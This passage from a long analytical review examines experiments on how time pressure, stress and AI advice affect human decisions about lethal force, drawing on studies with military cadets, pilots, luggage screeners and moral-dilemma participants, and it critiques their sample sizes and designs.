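In the blurred clips, cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones. The 27 cadets saw 12 clips each and made about 108 decisions for each kind of label. If those decisions were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of a correct label over an incorrect one would run from about −15 to +9 percentage points, so correct labels may have helped, hurt or made no difference. The researchers would have needed roughly 290 independent decisions for each kind of label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent.

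In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated share of correct decisions about a uniformed man with a rifle in the blurred footage was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and about 70 per cent with no label. A real difference of that size would matter a great deal, and hardly anyone would have expected people to do better with an incorrect label than with none, yet the difference was not statistically significant. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that some of the ethical concern about such software is premature, but their samples are too small to support that view.

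### Shooting the man with the camera

The researchers appear to have misread a more worrying result in the Australian data. They write that cadets were correct 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot, and infer that cadets hesitated to shoot. But half of the possible scenarios called for shooting and half for holding fire. If cadets saw equal numbers of each, those two figures would average 82.5 per cent, but the reported figure for clear footage as a whole is 77.6 per cent.

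The numbers fit if they describe the cadets' own choices, meaning that 96.1 per cent of their decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, the cadets shot nearly four in ten of the people holding a camera or phone in the clear clips, and about half of them in the blurred clips. The statistical model is consistent with this reading. For clear footage with an incorrect label, it gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision about a uniformed man with a rifle, but only 32 per cent if he holds a camera. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape.

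A correct label should have been most useful with that camera. But the model estimates one average effect of labels for both objects, so it cannot show whether labels helped when people most needed help.

Cadets stayed confident even when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. A procedure that gave extra review time only to officers who felt unsure would have missed many of these mistakes.

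Some participants found the clips drawn out and felt no urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues accept that people with plenty of time may have relied less on the labels than they would have under pressure. They did not vary the time available, so the study can't show how urgency would have changed the results. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. About half of the labels were incorrect, and the researchers recommend a more realistic reliability of 80 per cent for future trials.

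### When the evidence has gone

People sometimes keep trusting a machine that is wrong half the time. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online in a simplified drone-warfare task. Participants saw eight pictures of places, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

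When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so the reversals were not just a result of being asked twice. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were correct in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were correct. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

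Participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol they needed, so more time would not have let them check the robot's answer. The Australian cadets, by contrast, could look at the person, and many noticed when a label was incorrect. The two studies differ in other ways, including the participants and the form of the advice, but together they suggest that a minimum review time will achieve little unless the reviewer has evidence to check.

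Participants who gave in to the robot had been less confident in their first answer than those who resisted (an average of about 49 out of 100 against 66 in the laboratory). Participants were also less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they receive the AI's recommendation. However, their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, and in most cases of disagreement they changed it.

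Holbrook and colleagues did not study soldiers, and they emphasize that the task did not resemble real military targeting and was not particularly stressful. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they are uncertain, but the effect may be much larger or smaller among trained officers.

### Cadets who can check the picture

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared military and civilian participants. They gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random. The civilians were 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey that gave the same task to the public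 in nine countries.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets changed to an incorrect answer in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those trials include ones in which the AI was correct. For incorrect advice alone, the researchers' model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures still understate how often participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer, because they leave out people who had already made the same mistake and kept to it.

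Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. Cadets also recognised the aircraft better in practice rounds, with 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent, although the model adjusts for this.

The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same rate as the public. This is probably not a true false-rejection rate. The cadet analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of the easy trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

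Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had heard, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An armed force that overstates how reliable its software is could therefore lead even careful officers to accept more errors.

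The researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft participants could see, and they give no separate result for time, so the experiment cannot show whether the three extra seconds helped. It does show that many people can reject bad advice after a quick look at a clear picture.

### Advice without a deadline

Advice can sway military decisions even without time pressure. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a realistic command exercise. They then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. The researchers describe no time limit.

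After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians to save soldiers, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share who changed was almost the same with a robot adviser (49 per cent) as with a human one (48 per cent). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had another chance to think.

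Tossell and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the robot and the human was too small to matter in practice, which they defined as less than 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Researchers who want to claim that a shorter deadline does no harm could similarly set the largest fall in the error-detection rate they would tolerate, and recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

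Of these researchers, only the Belgian group isolated the effect of the time limit, and both limits it tested were measured in seconds. None of them compared 20 seconds with two or ten minutes, which is the kind of choice a commander faces with a target list.

| Experiment | Sample | Time limit | Planted errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | 36 Belgian cadets and officers, probably fewer in the analysis | 4 or 15 seconds | Not reported | No reported effect of time or AI on attacks; both AI and haste slightly lowered felt responsibility |
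| *Split-Second Decisions* | Cadets and officers | High or low time pressure | Yes, obviously wrong advice | AI led people to follow more bad recommendations; time pressure did not increase this |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 54 and 27 Australian cadets | Clips of about 20 seconds, with no sense of urgency | Yes, incorrect labels | No significant effect of labels, but the samples were too small to rule out a large one |
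| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, not a military sample | None for the decision | Yes, random advice | People reversed 58% and 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 members of the public | 10 or 7 seconds, not tested separately | Yes, advice correct or incorrect at random | Cadets switched to an incorrect answer after 8% of bad AI advice, the public after 18% |
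| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | None described | No, the dilemma had no agreed answer | 48% changed their choice after advice, whether from a robot or a human |

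## Timed experiments on automated advice and moral choices in other settings

Psychologists have studied how hurried people work with fallible machines in airport security, passport checks, drone control and airline cockpits. Most of these tasks have a correct answer, unlike the Belgian cadets' dilemmas, so researchers can count mistakes. Some of the samples are much larger. But the participants are mostly students or members of the public, and almost all the time limits are again measured in seconds.

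### Less time to find the machine's mistakes

In two experiments from 2022 that Salatino and colleagues cite, the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some participants worked alone, some had a highly reliable decision aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image, and time pressure made performance worse with or without the aid. In the second, the advice appeared after they inspected the image, and time pressure made performance worse only for those who worked alone.

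Salatino and colleagues describe only the first result, which they take as a sign that haste worsens decisions made with a machine. The second result suggests that an aid can prevent some of the effects of haste if people look at the evidence first. In both experiments, however, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used a task closer to military planning. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject a computer's recommendation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the task in which the participant chooses between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, their fuel use and how easily an outsider could spot them. Each factor has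 a percentage weight, and symbols on a map show conditions, such as rain, that change a vehicle's scores. The computer is wrong on 20 per cent of missions because it overlooks one of these conditions or miscalculates its effect.

Checking the computer's advice takes time, as an example shows. Suppose that travel time and visibility count for 40 per cent each and fuel for 20 per cent, and that lower scores are better. The first vehicle scores 30 for travel time, 20 for visibility and 40 for fuel, for a weighted total of 28. The second scores 35, 25 and 30, for a total of 30. The first looks better, but rain on its route adds 10 to its travel-time score, which raises its total to 32. If the computer does not account for the rain, it recommends the wrong vehicle, and the participant can discover the error only by noticing the symbol and redoing the comparison.

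With 12 seconds instead of 25, participants used the computer's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Participants also detected fewer of its errors, according to Salatino and colleagues. These results are better evidence for a longer review time than anything in the military experiments. They also support the idea that extra time helps more with subtle errors than with obvious ones like those in *Split-Second Decisions*.

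The face-matching experiment is harder to interpret. Its 129 participants saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, decided whether both showed the same person, and then saw the software's answer. When the software was wrong, its advice reduced the share of correct answers by 44 per cent after 2 seconds, 45 per cent after 5 and 31 per cent after 10. These differences were not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two software errors at each time limit.

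*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also reports that people with less time did worse on these pairs, averaged over their answers before and after the advice. A few more seconds may therefore raise the error-detection rate because people see the evidence better, even if they defer to a machine just as readily. Someone setting a minimum review time would want that improvement whatever its cause.

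*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment on how much 28 participants assessing pathology images relied on an AI's advice. Scores showed how far they moved from their own first judgement towards the AI's, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.11 for the difference, so the effect could be negligible or fairly large. These averages cannot show whether time pressure made the assessments worse, because moving towards the AI's judgement is an improvement when the AI is right.

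### Whether explanations help

Designers often suggest showing operators the reasons for a recommendation. Tatasciore and Loft tested this under both time limits. Participants who saw more of the computer's reasoning used its advice more accurately and trusted it more, but the shorter limit hurt their performance just the same. People in a hurry, like the health professionals in the triage study, have little time to read an explanation.

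Explanations may also help with only one of the two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct advice. In the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display had bar graphs showing how the computer had calculated each score. If the computer had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful reader could find the error. In the first experiment, 73 students rejected 8 per cent of the correct recommendations with the graphs and 12 per cent without them. They also rejected slightly fewer of the wrong recommendations with the graphs, but that difference was not significant.

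The researchers then pooled six of their group's experiments, apparently including the one with 12- and 25-second limits. On average, explanations made people faster and more accurate. But the gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting more correct advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the computer in general. If explanations had a similar effect in a targeting system, operators would approve more correct strikes without stopping any more wrong ones.

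When participants could choose whether to see the explanations, they opened the fuller display on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. About one in five never opened it. Participants opened it more often for missions they found difficult, but having the choice did not make them more accurate.

An explanation can lead people to check advice less. In an earlier experiment by Loft's group, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the computer's advice with a calculator, at a financial cost. Those who saw more of the computer's reasoning used the calculator less and did not make more correct decisions.

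Another option is to show people the information without a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that participants examined the information more closely without one. But the participants also decided more slowly and less accurately, so an armed force that removed recommendations to prevent automation bias could make more mistakes.

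Explanations written by language models raise the same doubts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment without a time limit. Such explanations changed how much people relied on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. People were best at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones when they saw the prediction alone. Those who read the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond after the text had fully appeared, though response times varied widely. Someone reading a log of how long officers spend on each recommendation could therefore mistake time spent being persuaded for careful review.

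### Pilots who had to consent

Airline pilots also work with machines that propose an action and wait for approval. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure.

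Some of the conflicts were in the instruction itself. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In others, the instruction was sound, but the flight computer carried it out in a way the pilot did not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at noticing these faults in execution, and missed them most often when the computer did more than they had expected.

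Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of a computer doing more than the pilot wants. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the approach. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is switching to a parallel runway. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check only that the computer has made the change they asked for.

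Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study in which a computer loaded the controllers' instructions automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. A crew that consents too quickly may therefore lose more time later, because it first has to work out what it agreed to.

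In another simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the information needed to catch the error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation probably based on the same experiment, found that pilots' low trust in the automation was associated with poor detection, although distrust might be expected to make them watch the computer more closely. High trust in air traffic control was also associated with poor detection. Warning officers that their software makes mistakes may not be enough to make them good at finding those mistakes.

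The pilot research is about 25 years old and cockpit displays have changed, but it shows a gap in the military trials, which planted errors only in the advice. An officer might approve a strike on a vehicle without noticing that the software has also chosen a larger weapon or moved the strike to a time when the street is busy. To test for this, experimenters would have to plant errors in how the software carries out a correct decision.

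### Why time pressure can improve results

Time pressure sometimes improves performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable automated aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice more and did as well as the aid or better. In a simulated drone task, the extra reliance helped when the aid was highly reliable and did harm when it was not.

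A simple model shows how the same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose each case has only two possible answers, and people follow the aid without checking in some cases and judge for themselves in the rest. With plenty of time, they follow the aid without checking in 50 per cent of cases and are right in 80 per cent of their own judgements. Under time pressure, they follow it without checking in 80 per cent of cases and are right in 65 per cent of their own judgements.

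| | Plenty of time | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions with an aid that is right 95% of the time | 87.5% | 89% |
| Correct decisions with an aid that is right 60% of the time | 70% | 61% |
| Share of the aid's errors that people reject | 40% | 13% |

With the better aid, the shorter time limit slightly raises overall accuracy, even though people catch only a third as many of the aid's errors. Overall accuracy alone would therefore favour the shorter limit. The error-detection rate at each time limit is the same for both aids because, in this model, it depends only on how often people judge for themselves and how well they do it.

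The difficulty of the task without help also matters. An earlier version of the face-matching experiment used easier faces and produced no significant effects, probably because people already did well without the software. With the harder faces, participants' unaided answers were right only 65 per cent of the time. When the software was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33 per cent of cases where they had been guessing, but only 7 per cent where they had felt definitely sure. Time pressure may therefore increase reliance mainly by making people unsure of their own judgement, and a shorter limit that still leaves them sure may do little harm.

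The luggage experiments suggest that people should see the evidence before the advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports another set of face-matching experiments, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves first. Deciding first is no guarantee, since participants in the timed face-matching experiment also did so and still gave up many correct answers. They could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, so they could check it only against their memory.

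Deciding before seeing the advice can also take longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster when the advice came first, with similar accuracy. An officer with a list of names would probably have time to judge each one before seeing the software's output, but a ship's crew with 44 seconds might not.

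*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also cites research in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's, which contradicts the common assumption that haste always increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this assumption to validate a new measure of reliance. It gives 40 people either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools. If the one-hour group scores higher, that will count as a sign that the measure works, so the experiment is weak evidence about time pressure itself.

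How people use extra time probably depends on whether they can check the advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes deliberated longer but tended to defer more to incorrect advice. In the experiment by Loft's group, higher stakes made people check more and reject more of the wrong recommendations. One possible reason is that Loft's participants had a calculator they could use to determine whether a recommendation was right.

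### Moral choices without a machine

Some decisions to use force have no answer that can be checked by calculation. Psychologists study such choices with dilemmas in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. They call making the sacrifice the utilitarian option. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people quickly feel an emotional resistance to killing someone and need slower reasoning to overcome it. If so, people under time pressure should choose the utilitarian option less often.

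In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested how time pressure affects moral choices, using 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds. The others had to wait 35 seconds before answering but had no time limit. They all judged whether it was right to divert a runaway trolley towards one worker instead of five, push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, divert deadly fumes towards one patient instead of three, or throw an injured person off a sinking lifeboat.

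| Dilemma | Utilitarian answers within 35 seconds | Utilitarian answers after a 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Hospital fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference of 3.3 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.103), but the sample was large enough for this null result to be informative. The p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.7 to +7.3 points, so a large average effect is unlikely, and so is the drop in utilitarian answers that Greene's theory predicts.

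However, the effect of time pressure varied between dilemmas. People in a hurry were clearly more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge and somewhat less willing to throw the injured person overboard. An armed force therefore could not assume from the average effect that time pressure leaves every kind of moral decision unchanged.

The 35-second limit may also have been too long to put people under much pressure. Tinghög and colleagues used a separate puzzle to check that their method made people rely more on intuition, but they allowed only 7 seconds for that puzzle. The published figures imply that about 4 per cent of participants missed the deadline on each dilemma, so most people had time to read the text and answer.

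Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, set a tighter limit. Their 53 students read each scenario at their own pace, then saw the proposed action and had either 8 seconds or unlimited time to accept or reject it. In dilemmas like the trolley switch, students chose the utilitarian option 71 per cent of the time under pressure and 68 per cent without it. In dilemmas like the footbridge, they chose it 22 per cent of the time in both groups. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and students without a limit took only 9 or 10 seconds on average, so the deadline reduced their time only slightly.

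Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues report mixed results in earlier experiments, with several finding fewer utilitarian choices under time pressure and others finding more or no difference. In the Belgian experiment, a 4-second limit did not change how often cadets attacked, which is consistent with the two null results. But these dilemmas supply all the facts at the start, so extra time is useful only for thinking. An officer with ten more minutes could also gather facts, for example by requesting another drone pass that might show the building is a school.

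## How simulations create stress and what it does to decisions

Participants in these timed experiments had to hurry, but they were not under fire. An officer in combat may be hurried, overloaded, exhausted and afraid at once. Researchers often call all four conditions stress, but each can affect decisions differently, so a trial that creates one is weak evidence about the other three.

### Time pressure, workload, fatigue and fear

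Time pressure is the sense of having less time than a task needs. Experimenters create it with a deadline, often with a visible countdown. Workload is how much a person has to do and keep in mind at once, and experimenters can raise it by adding a second task, such as answering radio calls while checking targets. If they send more targets in the same period, they raise both workload and time pressure and cannot tell which one caused the mistakes.

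To study fatigue, experimenters can keep participants awake overnight or test them at the end of a shift. A half-hour trial with rested volunteers leaves fatigue out, even though an officer who reviews dozens of names a day may be least careful late in the day.

Some experimenters create fear by warning participants that they may receive a mild electric shock, at a strength each participant has accepted beforehand. Others use social evaluation. In the Trier Social Stress Test, which psychologists in Germany introduced in 1993, participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic aloud in front of judges who show no sign of approval. This test creates a fear of embarrassment, which may differ from the fear of being killed.

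Noise is harder to classify, because it can distract people, frighten them or both. Harris et al. (2023), in *Use of immersive virtual reality-based experiments to study tactical decision-making*, played a siren through participants' headphones to make a simulated evacuation feel urgent. In *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, a 2025 virtual-reality experiment, participants at a simulated railway station saw a train derail and explode, heard people screaming and then watched a news report with the logo of a real Israeli channel.

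Fear can worsen decisions even when there is no deadline. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan threatened students with electric shocks while they solved problems on a computer with no time limit. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through them less systematically. If frightened officers behave the same way, a minimum review time will help them less than a trial with calm participants suggests, because they will leave some of it unused.

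Fear can also change which mistakes people make. In 2012 Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who either fired a gun or surrendered. In half of the test, a small cannon could fire plastic bullets at the officers, and during that half they shot more often at surrendering suspects. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that frightened officers acted more on what they expected to see. The Australian cadets who shot people holding cameras made a similar mistake without any threat to themselves.

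### Checking that participants feel stressed

The easiest way to check whether a simulation causes stress is to ask participants to rate how they felt. Ratings can separate time pressure from fear, but participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear, and soldiers may not want to admit that they were afraid.

Heart rate responds within seconds, so researchers can match it to a single decision. But it also rises when people move, talk or get excited. Cortisol, a hormone that researchers can measure in saliva, typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins. Researchers can therefore use a sample to tell that a session was stressful, but not which of several 44-second decisions caused the stress. Cortisol levels also fall through the day, so researchers need a sample from before the session and should test everyone at about the same hour.

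None of these bodily measures can reliably distinguish fear from anger, and the two may push decisions in opposite directions. Post, Slovic and McDermott, in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, cite earlier research in which fear made people avoid risks and anger made them take more. When they asked military respondents to imagine a major attack on the United States, 89 per cent expected to feel a high level of anger and only 29 per cent a high level of fear. People are often poor at predicting their emotions, but these answers are a good reason to ask participants about anger as well, since a simulation meant to frighten officers may mostly anger them.

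### Setting the clock

When a simulation tests a particular weapon, the time limit has to come from the weapon and its target, like the 44 seconds left to the ship's operator. Researchers studying time pressure in general have to choose a limit that hurries most people but still gives them time to answer.

Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, used a pilot study to set their time limits. Forty students at a Chinese university read 30 short dilemmas, in which they could drop an important task to help someone in danger, and pressed a key as soon as they finished each one. The researchers set a moderate limit of 3.0 seconds, which was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the times vary) below the average, and a strict limit of 1.9 seconds, which was two below. These limits imply a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds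 and an average of about 4.1. If the times follow a bell curve, 84 per cent of people need longer than the moderate limit and about 98 per cent need longer than the strict one.

The ten crews in the missile example needed 35 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. The same method would give them a moderate limit of 22 seconds, which eight of the ten would miss, and a strict limit of about 10 seconds. No crew would finish deciding within the strict limit, so experimenters would learn little from it about hurried decisions.

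Zhang and Huang's pilot measured how long people took to read, but in their main experiments participants read each scenario at their own pace and the time limit started only afterwards. The 84 per cent figure therefore does not show how many of them had too little time to decide. The pilot times are also suspiciously short. The two options alone came to at least 40 words, so the students would have had to read almost ten words a second, and many of them probably skimmed.

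The limits still had an effect. In the first experiment, with 150 students, those with less time reported more pressure on an eight-item questionnaire and chose to help far more often. In the second, with 120 students, the person in danger had the name of a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger.

| Person in danger | Chose to help, no limit | Chose to help, 3.0 seconds | Chose to help, 1.9 seconds |
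|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, first experiment | 34% | 62% | 69% |
| Stranger, second experiment | 19% | 28% | 35% |
| Acquaintance | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| Friend | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Random guessing by hurried people cannot fully explain these results, because it would move every figure towards 50 per cent, and help for friends moved away from it. But the strict limit raised help for strangers by 34 percentage points in the first experiment and only 16 in the second, with the same clock and the same dilemmas, so a calibrated clock does not guarantee the same size of effect in every study. Some of the published effect sizes also don't match the test statistics beside them, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

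In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) checked more than once whether participants felt under pressure. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people each made 84 choices about whether a driverless car should kill its passengers or the pedestrians in front of it. The dilemmas differed in how many people were at risk, whether any were children and whether the pedestrians were crossing against a red light. One group had 5 seconds per choice and the other had 60, and both saw a countdown on the screen.

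The group with 60 seconds rated the pressure at 4.0 on average and the group with 5 seconds rated it at 5.1, so cutting the time by a factor of twelve raised felt pressure by only about one point. The visible countdown may have made even the 60-second group feel hurried. People also got used to the deadline, and ratings fell from 5.6 after the first block of dilemmas to 4.8 and 4.9 after the later ones. These figures appear to come from the 5-second group, since they average out to its overall score. Missing the deadline also had little consequence, because the dilemma came back later.

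Even so, the people with 5 seconds chose to sacrifice the pedestrians in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for those with 60 seconds. A small rise in felt pressure can accompany a noticeable change in decisions, so experimenters need to measure both. They also need to repeat the pressure rating during a long trial, because a deadline that feels severe in the first ten minutes may feel routine after an hour.

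In one of their online studies, Frank and colleagues could not enforce the 5-second limit, so they excluded anyone in the 5-second group who took seven seconds or more, along with anyone in the 30-second group who answered too quickly. This removed 198 of 807 participants. It may also have left different kinds of people in the two groups, because one kept only those who had managed to answer fast and the other only those who had chosen to answer slowly.

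### The US Navy's programme

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy paid for a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Joan Johnston, a Navy psychologist who worked on it, said on The Human Behavior Podcast (*why high functioning teams fail with dr joan johnston*) that the stress included information overload and intense time pressure. The programme is therefore better evidence of how overload affects crews than of how fear does.

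The researchers built a simulator of the combat information centre, the room from which officers run a warship's defence. Teams followed aircraft and ships on their consoles while the researchers varied the workload and how ambiguous the contacts were, and recorded every action each person took. An aircraft that flies towards the ship and does not answer the radio, for example, is ambiguous because it could be an attacker or an airliner whose crew is listening on another frequency.

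Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that these tests showed experienced decision makers were "not well served" by their equipment. The researchers built a prototype aid that showed the evidence for competing explanations of a contact and reminded officers of the actions that were due. When eight expert teams used the prototype in a test, they sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

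Those results are encouraging, but an aid that makes officers readier to act could also lead them to fire at more airliners, so experimenters would have to count actions against harmless aircraft too.

The programme also tested training in which the contractor Alphatech taught teams to notice when a colleague was becoming overloaded and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. This leaves less talking to do at the busiest moments. The trained teams improved and did better than untrained teams. A detailed review of the data was inconclusive about the level of stress, perhaps because the high-stress and low-stress scenarios did not differ enough.

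Johnston and the psychologist James Driskell developed a method called stress exposure training. Trainees first learn what stress does to people, then practise coping with it, and finally perform the task while trainers gradually add stressors such as noise and deadlines. In a 2001 experiment by Driskell, Johnston and Eduardo Salas, people trained this way kept the benefit when they faced a new stressor or a new task. If this holds for targeting, the time a crew needs depends partly on its training, and a time limit based on untrained volunteers could be too long for a trained crew.

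The combined benefit of better displays and better training may not equal the sum of their separate benefits. A crew that practises with a display may also come to depend on it. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to study displays and training together in the last phase of the TADMUS programme.

### Minutes to answer a nuclear attack

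Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a nuclear-weapons researcher, built a simulation in which the decision maker faces a far worse outcome. In *The Nuclear Biscuit*, participants put on a virtual-reality headset, take the oath as US president and learn that missiles seem to be approaching. They must decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute in Hamburg (IFSH), describes a 15-minute limit and retaliatory options that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Sirens and insistent advisers add to the pressure.

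Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, citing an interview with Weiner, reports that about two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons even though they had heard that the warning might be a false alarm. The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'* reports that most people chose an option that escalated the war and very few declined to respond. Weiner told Riles that under pressure people fall back on familiar phrases and try to protect military assets more than human lives.

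Riles gives a president seven minutes to decide, probably because the briefing takes up the rest of the 15-minute window. The president would spend about half the window learning what was happening, much as a reviewer with 50 seconds per target spends some of that time opening the file.

The researchers describe the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they concluded that a president might not decide as rationally as US nuclear policy assumes. The high launch rate fits that conclusion, but it cannot by itself show how time pressure affected the decisions. Researchers would need to compare it with the launch rate of a group that had several hours to decide.

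The options a simulation offers may affect decisions as much as the time limit does. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, while most choose some form of retaliation when it is not. Weiner and Kütt have worked with Slovic on a paper about this effect. A good test would vary the time limit and the list of options separately. The options may also matter on a targeting screen that offers three ways to strike but no button for rejecting the target. Officers might approve fewer wrong strikes if the designer added that button, even with no extra time.

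Participants talked throughout the crisis, and what they said may be more informative than their final choice. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards. Other researchers could use them to count how many people asked whether the warning was real and measure how long they waited before asking.

### Stress and reliance on advice

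To learn whether stress makes officers accept more bad advice, experimenters have to create stress, measure it to confirm that it occurred, and count how many errors planted in the advice participants reject. A deadline alone does not reproduce fear well. Holbrook and colleagues measured how much people relied on a robot's advice about killing, but they did not consider their task particularly stressful.

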